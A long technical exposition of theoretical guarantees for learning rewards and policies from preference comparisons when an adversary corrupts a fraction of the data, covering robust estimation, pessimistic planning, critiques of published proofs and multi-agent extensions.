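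The third factor of H thus allows for the corrupted records being unevenly divided among the parts. If the planner splits the records at random after the corruption, each part has a corrupted fraction close to ε when N is large, and the same counting argument gives H²ε/ξ.

With a one-step horizon, the whole term disappears because the learner has no transitions to estimate and can pick the response with the highest fitted reward. For language models, this leaves only the error in the fitted reward.

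### The guarantee

Call a planner f(ε)-robust if, for any reward parameter, it returns a policy whose value is within f(ε) of the best possible for that reward. Let L be the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector, which is at most √H. Theorem 3.3 of Mandal and colleagues has three conditions:

- the difference covariance satisfies uniform coverage with ξ ≥ 5ε;
- the number of comparisons N is at least of order H^(3/2)·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²;
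- the planner is f(ε)-robust.

With the revised estimate of the reward error, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ f(ε) + 2√(Hd) · C₁ · (ε/ξ) · exp( 2L + √log(1/(2δε)) ),

where π* is the optimal policy and C₁ is a constant. The condition on N makes the sampling error no larger than the error from corruption, which is why N does not appear in the bound.

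Proposition 3.5 applies the theorem to R-LSVI. It also requires uniform coverage of the average covariance and a sample size of order poly(d)·log(1/δ)/ε². Then f(ε) is of order H³ε/ξ, and the gap is at most of order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) · ε · exp( 2L + √log(1/(2δε)) ).

Writing the exponential as a common factor is convenient but loose, since it belongs only to the reward term.

The condition ξ ≥ 5ε allows only a small amount of corruption when there are many features or steps. A feature difference has squared length at most 4L², and this variation has to be shared among Hd directions, so ξ is at most 4/(d√H) and ε is at most 0.8/(d√H). With 100 features and a single step, the theorem covers at most 0.8% corruption, even for an ideally balanced dataset.

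Mandal and colleagues describe the dependence on corruption as ε^(1−o(1)), meaning that the exponent slowly approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. The factor exp(√log(1/(2δε))) grows faster than any power of log(1/ε) but more slowly than any power of 1/ε. With δ = 5%, it is about 14 at ε = 1% and about 21 at ε = 0.1%, so this tenfold reduction in corruption reduces the reward term only 6.7-fold.

The factor exp(2L) does not depend on ε, so the rate remains near-linear in ε however large the factor is. But L may be as large as √H, in which case the factor is about 7 for one step and almost 500 million for 100 steps.

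### Why the error is almost proportional to ε

The proof first bounds the distance between θ̂ and the true parameter θ*, and then converts this distance into lost reward.

Suppose the alternating method has stopped, and let g be the slope of the kept records' average log-likelihood at θ̂ in the direction of θ*. The log-likelihood's curvature is at most cL² for some constant c, so a step towards θ* would improve it by at least g²/(2cL²). Since the method stopped because no improvement of ε² was left, g is at most of order Lε. If the step would lead outside the permitted parameters, concavity gives g ≤ ε²/‖θ* − θ̂‖ instead. This case is harmless because the second bound exceeds the first only when θ̂ is already within order ε/L of θ*.

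Filtering matters for bounding the curvature of the log-likelihood. An adversary who plants very large feature vectors can make the log-likelihood curve so sharply that its slope can be steep even when the improvement is tiny. Stability limits the curvature by guaranteeing that the kept records have limited spread, whichever share of them the fit keeps.

The next step compares the clean records with the corrupted ones. Averaged over the clean distribution, the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ* is zero. The clean records in the kept set are not a random sample, though. The adversary may have replaced the most informative εN records, and the fit may have discarded another εN. The proof controls the effect with a moment bound: if the k-th moments of the gradient are bounded, removing a 2ε share of the records shifts the average by at most an amount of order

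k·L·(2ε)^(1−1/k) / δ^(1/k),

plus a sampling term. A larger k brings the exponent of ε closer to 1 but also increases the factor k in front. The proof chooses k = √log(1/(2δε)), which turns the powers of ε and δ into exactly 2ε·exp(√log(1/(2δε))). This is the source of the slowly growing factor in the theorem. The proof then absorbs the remaining k into the constant C₁, which is not strictly allowed because k grows as ε falls. The slip costs only another slowly growing factor.

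Coverage provides the force that holds the estimate near the truth. A single record's log-likelihood has curvature σ′(xᵀθ)·xxᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Under uniform coverage the average of xxᵀ is at least ξL in every direction, and the removal of a few clean records lowers it only a little. The log-likelihood is therefore strongly concave: the further θ̂ moves from θ*, the harder the clean records pull it back. If σ′ is never below 1/κ, this pull is at least of order (ξL/κ)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖. The distortion from the missing and the corrupted records is of order Lε·exp(√log(1/(2δε))). At the point where the two balance, L cancels and

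‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · κ · (ε/ξ) · exp( √log(1/(2δε)) ).

The link constant κ is the largest slope of the inverse logistic function over the possible preference probabilities. It measures how much a small error in a win rate can grow when the learner converts the win rate into a reward difference.

To get from parameters to policies, write V(π; θ) for the value of π under reward parameter θ, and V*(θ) for the best value any policy achieves under θ. The suboptimality gap then has three parts:

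[V*(θ*) − V*(θ̂)] + [V*(θ̂) − V(π̂; θ̂)] + [V(π̂; θ̂) − V(π̂; θ*)].

The middle part is the planner's own error, at most f(ε). The other two measure how much values change when θ̂ replaces θ*. Mandal and colleagues bound the first by √(Hd)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖ and the last by √H·‖θ̂ − θ*‖. The √d in the first bound is avoidable because every policy's average feature vector has length at most √H. Each policy's value therefore changes by at most √H·‖θ̂ − θ*‖, and so does the maximum over policies.

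### The reversed inequality

In their joint analysis of reward modeling and DPO, Zhou and colleagues describe these results as either suboptimal or lacking in rigour because of gaps in the proof. The two criticisms concern different theorems. The results for weaker coverage are suboptimal, they argue, because the gap there grows like ε^(1/4) and they obtain √ε when only labels are corrupted. Their charge of an actual error concerns uniform coverage. They say that the bound in Theorem 3.3 lacks a factor 1/γ, where

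1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B)

and B is the largest possible difference in reward. This is the link constant κ.

They trace the omission to one line in the proof of Lemma 3.2, which bounds the distance between θ̂ and θ*. With z = xᵀθ, the second derivative of a record's log-likelihood is

−xxᵀ / (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))².

The 2024 text bounds the second derivative from above by −xxᵀ/4, using the fact that e^u + e^(−u) is at least 2. That fact instead shows that the second derivative is at least −xxᵀ/4, because a larger denominator brings the negative fraction closer to zero. The proof needs the smallest curvature, but 1/4 is the largest possible and occurs only when the two options are equally good. At a reward difference of 4, the curvature is 0.018, about one-fourteenth of the value the proof assumes.

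Other parts of the paper support the objection. Mandal and colleagues define κ in their preliminaries and use it in their theorems for weaker coverage, but not in this theorem. In the one-feature example, too, the same attack caused a larger error when the true reward difference was larger.

The objection does not change the rate in ε. Zhou and colleagues say that the correct bound for the algorithm has the additional factor, but they do not claim that the algorithm fails. They also acknowledge that their own better bounds are for an easier problem, in which the adversary cannot corrupt the features.

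### What the revision repairs

The paper Mandal and colleagues published at AISTATS in May 2025 has the same abstract as the 2024 preprint. The revised proof from July 2026 differs from the original in three main ways.

| | February 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trimmed fit | Random split | Random split, robust covariance estimate, whitening, filtering |
| Slope that may remain when the fit stops | Order ε | Order Lε |
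| Factor multiplying ε/ξ in the reward error | exp(√log(1/(2δε))) | exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))) |

The new factor exp(2L) resolves the objection because, if reward differences never exceed L, κ is at most 4e^L, which exp(2L) covers up to a constant. Whitening and filtering are needed for a different reason. As Zhou and colleagues summarize it, the analysis by Awasthi and colleagues deals with corrupted labels, whereas the adversary here can also plant features. Both steps would be needed even if the original inequality had been correct, unless the learner had another way to limit planted features.

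The revision puts the missing factor in the right place but does not justify its size in general. The proof assumes that |xᵀθ| is at most L, while the algorithm permits parameters of length √(Hd), which can give reward differences of order H√d. Even if the true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, two trajectories can differ by H, and exp(2L) covers differences only up to about 2√H. The factor may therefore be too small for trajectories longer than four steps. Writing κ for the actual range of rewards, and restricting the fit to parameters that keep rewards within it, would fix this.

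The revised proof also requires ξ to be at least of order ε·log(1/ε), which for small ε is stronger than the theorem's condition ξ ≥ 5ε. Its robust covariance estimate needs a sample size polynomial in d^(log(1/ε)). For 100 features and ε = 1%, d^(log(1/ε)) is about 1.6 billion, while the theorem's d/ε² is one million. The last line of the proof also has a 3/ξ term that the stated bound does not include. As printed, the bound in that line does not shrink with ε, though a factor of ε may be missing from the term.

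These defects do not put the near-linear rate itself in doubt, because bounded features allow a much shorter argument. No genuine pair of trajectories has a feature difference longer than 2L. The learner can discard any record that violates this limit and then use plain maximum likelihood over a bounded set of parameters that contains θ*. Each remaining corrupted record contributes a gradient of length at most 2L, so together they shift the average by at most 2Lε. The clean records that the adversary replaced account for at most another 2Lε. Removing those records lowers the average of xxᵀ by at most 4εL² in any direction. For large N, balancing these quantities as before gives

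‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ κ · (4Lε + sampling error) / (ξL − 4εL²).

If ξ is at least 8εL, the part due to corruption is at most 8κε/ξ. This bound is linear in ε, without the factor exp(√log(1/(2δε))), and holds even if the adversary rewrites trajectories. Zhou and colleagues bound the influence of corrupted labels in much the same way.

Under these assumptions, neither trimming nor whitening is necessary for the rate. They can still reduce the error when the planted records are conspicuous. In the third row of the trimming table, for example, trimming raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.85. On the clean data in the same table, however, it moved a correct estimate of 1.00 to 1.46.

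## What can be guaranteed when the data cover only the target policy?

When the comparisons leave out some feature directions, the reward estimate can be far from the truth however much data the learner has. Suppose there are two features and no recorded pair differs in the second. Every value of the second parameter then gives the same likelihood, so the trimmed fit from the previous section may return any value for it that the length limit allows. There is therefore no useful bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

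Mandal and colleagues use pessimism so that the learner can still compete with a target policy that does not need the missing direction. But the planner also works from corrupted data. Their bound on the suboptimality gap grows like ε^(1/4) if the planner returns only a policy and an estimated value, and like √ε if it also returns the policy's average features.

### A confidence set based on likelihood

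Lemma 4.2 of their paper measures the error of the estimate by how well it fits the data, not by its distance from the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/N) Σₙ log[ P_θ̂(oₙ | xₙ) / P_θ*(oₙ | xₙ) ] ≤ 6εH√d + c·(d/N)·log(HN/δ),

where the sum runs over all records, including the corrupted ones, and c is a constant. The estimate may fit the corrupted data better than the true parameter does, but only by this much per record.

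The last term accounts for ordinary overfitting and vanishes as N grows. The term with ε accounts for corruption. Features and parameters have bounded norm, so changing the parameter changes the log-likelihood of a single record by at most order H√d. The εN corrupted records can therefore shift the average by at most order εH√d. Trimming adds two more contributions of the same order, because the fit ignores some records and stops slightly short of its maximum. Plain maximum likelihood avoids both and satisfies the same bound.

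The confidence set Θ consists of every parameter θ that

- has length at most √(Hd), and
- has an average log-likelihood no more than ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N)·log(HN/δ) below that of θ̂.

The set Θ contains the true parameter with high probability. It is also convex because the log-likelihood of logistic regression is concave, so if two parameters fit well enough, every parameter on the line segment between them does too.

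*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced this kind of set for clean preference data, where the slack needs no ε term. Earlier work with linear rewards used an ellipsoid around the estimate, defined by the covariance of the recorded features. An adversary who plants trajectories would distort that covariance, whereas the slack ζ already allows for planted records.

With poor coverage, the slack has to be about as large as ε. In the rare-feature example, a share p of the comparisons shows the feature. With ε at 1% and p at 100%, the true parameter's average log-likelihood is 0.00025 below the estimate's. If p is 4%, the gap is 0.0056, more than 20 times as large. A learner that cannot tell how the adversary distributed its changes has to allow for the worst case.

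### From likelihood to lost reward

Suppose for now that the learner finds the policy that does best under the least favourable parameter in Θ. Let θ† be the parameter in Θ that makes the target policy look worst relative to the reference policy. The suboptimality gap is then at most the average of

(φ(τ) − φ(τ_ref))ᵀ(θ* − θ†),

where the target policy produces τ and the reference policy produces τ_ref. Three steps bound this average.

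1. **Coverage.** If the reference policy is μ₁, which produced the second trajectory in each recorded pair, the average is at most √C times the root-mean-square of xᵀ(θ* − θ†) over the clean data. Here C is the relative condition number.
2. **The link function.** The quantity xᵀ(θ* − θ†) is an error in a reward difference. It is at most κ times the corresponding error in a preference probability.
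3. **Likelihood.** The mean squared error in these probabilities is at most of the order of the slack, εH√d plus the sampling term.

Together they give a loss of at most

c·κ·√C · [ √(εH)·d^(1/4) + √((d/N)·log(HdN/δ)) ].

The square root of ε comes from the third step. The log-likelihood is almost flat near its maximum, so a small loss of fit allows a much larger change in the parameter. In the fully covered version of the example, with ε = 1%, the estimate is 0.95 and the slack is 0.06 per record. The set Θ runs from 0.21 up to the length limit of 1. If ε is 100 times smaller, the lower end is 0.92, so the set extends about 0.08 below the estimate instead of 0.74, which makes the error roughly ten times smaller.

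Such a wide set makes the learner more cautious than necessary. In this example, the adversary can have moved the win rate by only one percentage point, so the true parameter could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1. A learner that planned with 0.90 would accept the first section's optional action with a penalty of 0.7, but one that plans with 0.21 declines it and forgoes 0.3.

The link constant κ can be a much larger factor. It equals 2 + e^R + e^(−R) if reward differences can reach R. This factor is missing from the original proof for uniform coverage.

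| Largest reward difference R | Least likely preference | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.67% | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |

The range R has to cover every parameter in Θ, not only the true one, because the second step compares θ* with θ†. The length limit alone is too loose. With 100 features and one step, it allows reward differences of up to 20, for which κ is about 485 million. A learner that knows a smaller range can restrict Θ to parameters whose reward differences stay within it. These constraints are linear in θ, so Θ remains convex.

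### Pessimism as a convex minimization

The pessimistic policy is the one with the largest minimum advantage over the reference policy across all parameters in Θ. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding this policy is computationally hard in general, and suggests a practical version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty. The problem has a more convenient form when rewards are linear.

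Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches state s at step h and takes action a there. The policy's average features at that step are λ_h = Σ q_h(s, a)φ(s, a), and its value is

V(π; θ) = Σ_h λ_hᵀθ_h.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in θ. The optimal value V*(θ) is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. For example, suppose a robot can steer left, go straight or steer right, with features 1, 0 and −1. The three policies have values θ, 0 and −θ, so V*(θ) = |θ|.

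The value is also linear in the probabilities q_h, and the possible q_h form a convex set. A standard minimax theorem therefore allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. Writing φ_ref for the average features of the reference policy, the worst-case advantage of the pessimistic policy equals

min over θ in Θ of [ V*(θ) − φ_refᵀθ ].

This is a convex function on a convex set, so the learner can minimize it by projected subgradient descent. The method uses subgradients because V* is not differentiable everywhere. A subgradient of V* at θ is a vector g with V*(θ′) ≥ V*(θ) + gᵀ(θ′ − θ) for every θ′. In each round, the learner steps in the direction opposite a subgradient of the whole objective, then moves to the nearest point of Θ.

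All of these results assume that rewards are linear in θ. Mandal and colleagues say that non-convex reward functions, including neural networks with every layer trained, would need new proof techniques.

### Slopes from a planner that returns only values

R-LSVI, the robust planner from the previous section, returns a policy and an estimated value for any reward parameter, but no subgradient. Algorithm 3 of Mandal and colleagues estimates the subgradient from the values alone, using a smoothing technique by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny.

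1. Split the dataset in half. Fit θ̂ to one half and construct Θ.
2. At the current parameter θ_t, draw K random directions u₁, …, u_K from a standard normal distribution.
3. Run the planner on the other half at θ_t and at each θ_t + ωu_k, where ω is a small width, and record the estimated values V̂.
4. Estimate the slope by averaging, over k, the vectors u_k·[ V̂(θ_t + ωu_k) − V̂(θ_t) − ω·φ_refᵀu_k ]/ω.
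5. Take a step against this slope, return to the nearest point of Θ, and repeat from step 2 for T rounds.
6. Average all the parameters visited and run the planner once more with this average θ̄. Return the resulting policy.

Step 4 gives a positive weight to directions in which the value rises and a negative weight to those in which it falls, so the weighted average points towards higher values. With exact values and many directions, this average would be the gradient of a smoothed objective, which replaces the objective at each point with its average over a neighbourhood of width about ω.

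Suppose that each of the planner's values may be wrong by f(ε). The difference between two of them may then be wrong by 2f(ε), and the slope by an amount of order f(ε)/ω. If values are accurate to 0.01, the slope may be wrong by about 0.2 at a width of 0.1 and by about 2 at a width of 0.01. Increasing the width ω reduces this error but blurs the kinks of V*, which adds an error proportional to ω. The sum of f(ε)/ω and ω is smallest when ω is √f(ε), where it equals 2√f(ε), so no width makes the total error proportional to f(ε).

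Theorem 4.3 puts the pieces together. If C is finite, the planner is f(ε)-robust and N is at least of order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap to the target policy is at most

f(ε) + 8√f(ε)·(Hd)^(1/4) + c·κ·√C · [ √(εH)·d^(1/4) + √((d/N)·log(HdN/δ)) ].

For R-LSVI under a finite relative condition number, and with enough data, f(ε) is of order H²d√(Cε). Its square root is H√d·(Cε)^(1/4), which gives the fourth root in Proposition 4.5:

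V(π*) − V(π̃) ≤ Õ( H²dκ√(Cε) ) + Õ( H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(Cε)^(1/4) ).

Here C must bound the relative condition numbers for both rewards and planning. The first term is looser than necessary because κ applies only to the reward error, not to the planner's error of H²d√(Cε).

Because the second term scales with the fourth root of the corrupted fraction, halving the term requires a 16-fold reduction in that fraction, compared with fourfold for a square root. Mandal and colleagues point out that √ε is achievable under the same kind of coverage when the learner observes rewards directly. The extra square root comes from estimating slopes with a planner that returns only values.

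The proof understates the powers of H and d in the fourth-root term because it omits a factor, the distance between two parameters, which can be as large as 2√(Hd). An error in the slope must be multiplied by this distance to turn it into an error in value. Restoring the factor does not change the dependence on ε.

The algorithm's reward stage needs ε for the slack ζ, and without full coverage its R-LSVI stage needs ε for the penalty on uncertain actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the second requirement is unavoidable, since no offline method can adapt to an unknown ε in that setting. In practice the learner would have to use an upper limit on ε, and a cautious limit makes the bound worse.

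### Slopes from average features

No finite differences are necessary if the planner can report its policy's average features. Let π be within f of the best policy for θ, and let λ be its average features over all H steps. Then, for every θ′,

V*(θ′) ≥ V(π; θ′) = V(π; θ) + λᵀ(θ′ − θ) ≥ V*(θ) − f + λᵀ(θ′ − θ).

So λ is a subgradient of V* at θ up to an error of f. The planner's error enters once and is not divided by a small width, and the square root that produced ε^(1/4) disappears.

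In one-step problems such as language modelling, these features are easy to obtain. The learner picks the response with the highest reward under θ for each prompt and averages the features of these responses over the prompts. If the features are bounded, corrupted prompts shift this average by at most order ε. The fourth root therefore does not arise, and the main corruption term is the reward error κ√(Cε)·d^(1/4).

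With several steps, average features depend on transitions the learner does not know. For this case, Mandal and colleagues construct a planner, Algorithm 7, by adapting a method that Gabbianelli and colleagues designed for clean data, observed rewards and an infinite horizon.

### The linear program behind the planner

Planning for a fixed θ is a linear program. It chooses probabilities q_h(s, a) ≥ 0 and vectors λ_h to maximize Σ_h λ_hᵀθ_h, subject to three kinds of constraint:

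- **Start.** Σ_a q₁(s, a) = ρ(s) for every state s, where ρ is the distribution of starting states.
- **Flow.** Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = λ_hᵀμ_h(s′) for every state s′. The probability of being in s′ has to equal the probability of arriving there.
- **Features.** λ_h = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a)φ(s, a).

Because transition probabilities are linear in the features, the total probability of arriving in s′ depends on q_h only through λ_h.

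The Lagrangian weights violations of the start and flow constraints by the multipliers v_h(s), and violations of the features constraint by the vector multiplier w_h. At the solution, v_h(s) is the value of being in state s and φ(s, a)ᵀw_h is the value of taking action a there. The planner searches for a saddle point, where changing q and λ cannot raise the Lagrangian and changing v and w cannot lower it. Because the number of states may be enormous, the planner stores only d-dimensional vectors for each step and computes q and v from them where needed.

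The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ_h is

θ_h + Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′)v_{h+1}(s′) − w_h,

which contains the unknown transition measures μ_h. Let Λ_h be the covariance E[φφᵀ] of the features recorded at step h. Multiplying the slope by Λ_h turns it into an average over recorded transitions:

E[ φ(s, a)·( r_h(s, a) + v_{h+1}(s′) − φ(s, a)ᵀw_h ) ].

The bracketed quantity is the reward plus the next state's value, minus the current estimate of the action's value. The learner can compute it from a single record, using the reward implied by θ. But recovering the slope from this average requires Λ_h⁻¹, and Λ_h is also unknown.

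Gabbianelli and colleagues avoid the inverse by substituting λ_h = Λ_hβ_h. The slope with respect to β_h is then the average above. The slope with respect to w_h also becomes an average over records, because Λ_hβ_h = E[φ·φᵀβ_h].

The new variable β_h plays the role of the vector y in the definition of the generalized coverage ratio ν, so a bound on ν limits the norm of the vectors β_h that the planner has to search over.

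### Robust averages

Algorithm 7 alternates between updating w to lower the Lagrangian and updating β to raise it, using a fresh group of records for every round and step. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a positive multiple of its estimated value, φ(s, a)ᵀw_h. After the last round, the algorithm multiplies the average of the β_h by a robust estimate of Λ_h and uses the resulting vectors v̂_h as the policy's average features.

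Corrupted records affect the result through the averages, so Mandal and colleagues replace each average with a robust mean estimate, using a method by Ilias Diakonikolas and coauthors. If the clean vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction and the group has at least order (d/ε)·log d records, the estimate's error is of order σ√ε. These errors add up over the H steps.

Theorem 5.3 gives the result. If the generalized coverage ratio is at most ν and N is at least of order (H²d⁴ν⁴/ε²)·(log²d + log²A), where A is the number of actions, the planner falls short of the best value by at most

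O( ν√ε·H²d^(3/2) )

in expectation. The features it returns form a subgradient up to an error of the same order, and the running time is polynomial in H and d.

The proof of this bound takes the largest eigenvalue of Λ_h to be at most d. Features have length at most 1, so the eigenvalue is at most 1 and the factor of d is unnecessary. The proof bounds the length of β_h by ν, but the definition of the ratio bounds the squared length by ν, so a factor of √ν is enough when ν is above 1. The proof also requires the coverage condition to hold separately at each step, with Λ_h in place of Σ_avg, the matrix in the stated assumption.

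The robust mean may not be the best choice either, because its guarantee is meant for arbitrarily long vectors. Here the features and the permitted β_h and w_h are bounded, so the learner could discard impossible records and take an ordinary average. Corruption would shift this average by an amount proportional to ε instead of √ε. The planner's contribution to the error could then be nearly linear in ε, although the reward error from the likelihood set would still grow like √ε.

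A less obvious gap is that the proof treats the returned features, Λ_hβ_h, as the average features of the current policy. The two are equal only if the iterates satisfy the feature and flow constraints, which is not guaranteed before the planner reaches a saddle point.

### The √ε guarantee

Algorithm 4 walks downhill over Θ as before, but uses the planner's average features as the slope. Theorem 5.1 assumes a finite relative condition number and a planner whose values and subgradients are accurate to f(ε). If the subgradients have length at most G and N is at least of order H^(3/2)dG/f(ε)², the gap is at most

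2f(ε) + c·κ·√C · [ √(εH)·d^(1/4) + √((d/N)·log(HdN/δ)) ].

This bound contains f(ε) instead of √f(ε). Proposition 5.4 uses the planner of Theorem 5.3 and bounds the gap by O(ν√ε·H²d^(3/2)).

This proposition assumes both a finite relative condition number and a bounded generalized coverage ratio. The paper's introduction and conclusion mention only the ratio, but the ratio concerns planning and does not measure which reward differences can be learned from the annotators' choices.

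The proposition also drops the reward term that Theorem 5.1 contains. The full bound is of order

ν√ε·H²d^(3/2) + κ√(CHε)·d^(1/4).

The missing term does not change the rate in ε, but it can be larger than the planning term. With 100 features, one step, ν = 1 and C = 25, it is smaller than the planning term if the largest reward difference is 2, and more than twice as large if the largest difference is 5. The paper's summary table does include κ, but not C.

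Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dε for linear Markov decision processes with observed rewards, so a better rate than √ε might still be possible.

### Returning a policy that is actually pessimistic

Both algorithms end by averaging the parameters they visited and planning for the average θ̄. The steering robot example shows that the resulting policy need not be nearly the best one under the least favourable parameter, contrary to the claim in the proofs.

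Suppose the confidence set for θ, the reward of steering left, is −1 to 1, and the reference policy goes straight. The objective is |θ|, which is smallest at 0. The walk's average θ̄ ends close to 0 but rarely exactly there. If it is 0.001, the best policy for θ̄ steers fully left, which loses 1 compared with going straight if the true parameter is −1. A pessimistic learner would have gone straight, since steering either way could lose 1.

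This loss exceeds the bound in Theorem 5.1. If the target is the policy that goes straight, it never differs from the reference policy, so C is 0 and the reward term disappears. The planner can be arbitrarily accurate in this one-step problem, so the bound is close to 0, while the actual loss is 1.

The error is in one inequality in the proof of Theorem 4.3. Comparing the worst cases of two policies requires the largest difference between their values over all parameters in Θ, but the proof uses the smallest. The proof of Theorem 5.1 repeats the error.

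Coverage is also a problem, because the objective contains V*(θ), the value of the best policy for θ, and the planner has to estimate it at every parameter the walk visits. Even when the data cover the target policy well, the best policy for some of these parameters may do things that never appear in the data. For example, if no recorded trajectory steers right, the planner cannot predict where steering right leads, yet it may be the best choice under some parameters in Θ. Read strictly, the theorems require data that cover the best policy for every parameter the planner is given.

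A standard technique from the theory of repeated games solves both problems for the method that uses average features. The learner keeps the policy π_t that the planner returned in each round and, at the end, picks one of them at random. For every θ in Θ, the average advantage of these policies over the reference policy satisfies

(1/T) Σ_t [ V(π_t; θ) − V(π_ref; θ) ]
≥ (1/T) Σ_t [ V(π_t; θ_t) − V(π_ref; θ_t) ] − O(1/√T)
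≥ (1/T) Σ_t [ V(π*; θ_t) − V(π_ref; θ_t) ] − f(ε) − O(1/√T)
≥ min over θ′ in Θ of [ V(π*; θ′) − V(π_ref; θ′) ] − f(ε) − O(1/√T).

The first inequality holds because, for linear functions in general, the parameters that gradient descent visits do almost as well on average as the best fixed parameter. This inequality requires the slope in each round to be the average features of π_t. The second requires only that the planner do nearly as well as the target policy at each θ_t, and the third holds because an average is never below the minimum.

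The last line is what the three-step argument from likelihood to lost reward requires. With this change, the √ε rate holds even if the data cover only the target policy, as long as the planner's features are accurate. In the steering example, the learner would steer left and right about equally often, so its expected reward would be close to that of going straight, whatever the true parameter is.

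The repair does not carry over directly to the smoothing method. That method computes slopes from differences between estimated values, and these slopes need not match the average features of any policy the planner returned. This argument therefore does not close the gap in the ε^(1/4) guarantee.

### Sample sizes and planner calls

The two methods also differ greatly in cost. The table uses the orders of magnitude that Mandal and colleagues state, without constants and logarithms.

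| | Smoothing (Algorithm 3) | Average features (Algorithms 4 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage for rewards | Finite C | Finite C |
| Coverage for planning | Finite C | Bounded ν |
| Rate in ε | ε^(1/4) | √ε |
| Comparisons N | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ | H²d⁴ν⁴/ε² |
| Planner calls | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ | 1/(εν) |
| N for d = 100, H = 1, ε = 1%, ν = 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² |
| Planner calls in the same case | 10¹⁶ | 100 |

The smoothing method needs so many calls because it must average out the randomness of the directions u_k in every round. With average features, one call per round is enough. The count 1/(εν) falls as ν grows only because a larger ν loosens the error bound, which lets the walk stop earlier.

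The figure of 10¹⁶ comparisons is an artefact of the proof of Theorem 4.3, which requires N to be at least the number of rounds T times the number of directions K, as if every planner call used up a record. Algorithm 3 gives the planner the same half of the dataset each time. The error bound for R-LSVI needs only about H·poly(d)/ε records, plus some allowance for running it on many related reward parameters.

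The number of calls is a drawback, but the stated figure is unreliable. Its 1/ε³ factor comes from requiring an accuracy of ε. The planner's error f(ε) is of order √ε, so an accuracy of that order would be enough and would reduce the factor to 1/ε^(3/2). However, the quantities in the proof multiply to H^(7/2), not H^(3/2), which matters for long trajectories.

A bound with a better rate in ε can still be larger. With 100 features, one step and C = ν = 1, the planning terms as printed are about 100√ε + 32ε^(1/4) for smoothing and 1,000√ε for average features. The average-features term is smaller only if ε is below roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the unnecessary factor d from Theorem 5.3 reduces that term to about 10√ε, which is smaller than the smoothing term at every ε.

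The comparison also depends on ν, which can be large even when C is small. In the earlier example with 1,000 state–action pairs and data from the target policy, C was 1 and ν was 1,000. Compared with ν = 1, this makes the guarantee for the method with average features 1,000 times weaker and its required sample size 10¹² times larger.

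## Do the guarantees carry over to several agents?

When several agents share an environment, such as cars at a junction or programs trading in a market, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. There is no single value to maximize, so the learner looks for an equilibrium. Nika and colleagues extend the single-agent results to this case and state the same rates, near-linear in ε under uniform coverage and √ε under a weaker condition. Their proof of the √ε rate has a gap, which a change to the algorithm can close only if computing time is not a constraint.

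### Games and equilibria

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with n agents. At each step the agents choose actions simultaneously, the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Rewards and transitions are linear in d features of the state and the joint action, and agent i has its own reward parameter θ_i. Each comparison has n labels, one per agent, and each label follows the Bradley–Terry model for that agent's reward. The adversary may rewrite up to εN records, including both trajectories and all n labels in each.

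In a product policy π, the agents randomize independently. Let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of everyone except agent i. The Nash gap is

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

Each term of the gap is the most agent i could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium, and with one agent it equals the usual suboptimality gap. Since the gap is a sum over agents, a bound proportional to n does not mean that the average agent does worse as n grows.

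A coarse correlated equilibrium lets the agents coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. They could choose the side by tossing a shared coin, and no pair of independent policies can reproduce the resulting behavior. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains on average by rejecting the joint plan in advance and following its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition.

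### Why the data must cover deviations

For one agent, it was enough that the data cover a good policy. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two small games to show that covering an equilibrium is not enough, even with clean data. One player chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a low payoff, and the other chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a high one.

| Joint action | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data |
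|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| a₂, b₁ | 1 | 0 | no |
| a₁, b₂ | 0 | 1 | no |
| a₂, b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. The data contain both action pairs, but the labels are uniformly random in either game, so the learner cannot distinguish the two games. If the players choose a₁ with probability q and b₁ with probability p, the Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. These add up to 1, so every policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in at least one of the games.

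Whether a joint action is an equilibrium depends on what each player would get by deviating, so the data must cover those deviations. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that omitting even one can make it impossible to reliably learn an equilibrium. In their example, the data cover three of the four joint actions and give their exact payoffs, yet any learner has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of two games.

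Unilateral coverage rules this out. It requires the data to cover some Nash equilibrium π* and every policy in which one agent deviates from π*. In the linear setting, this means that the relative condition numbers of all these policies, for both rewards and planning, are at most some finite C. Nika and colleagues write the condition with the reciprocals of these numbers.

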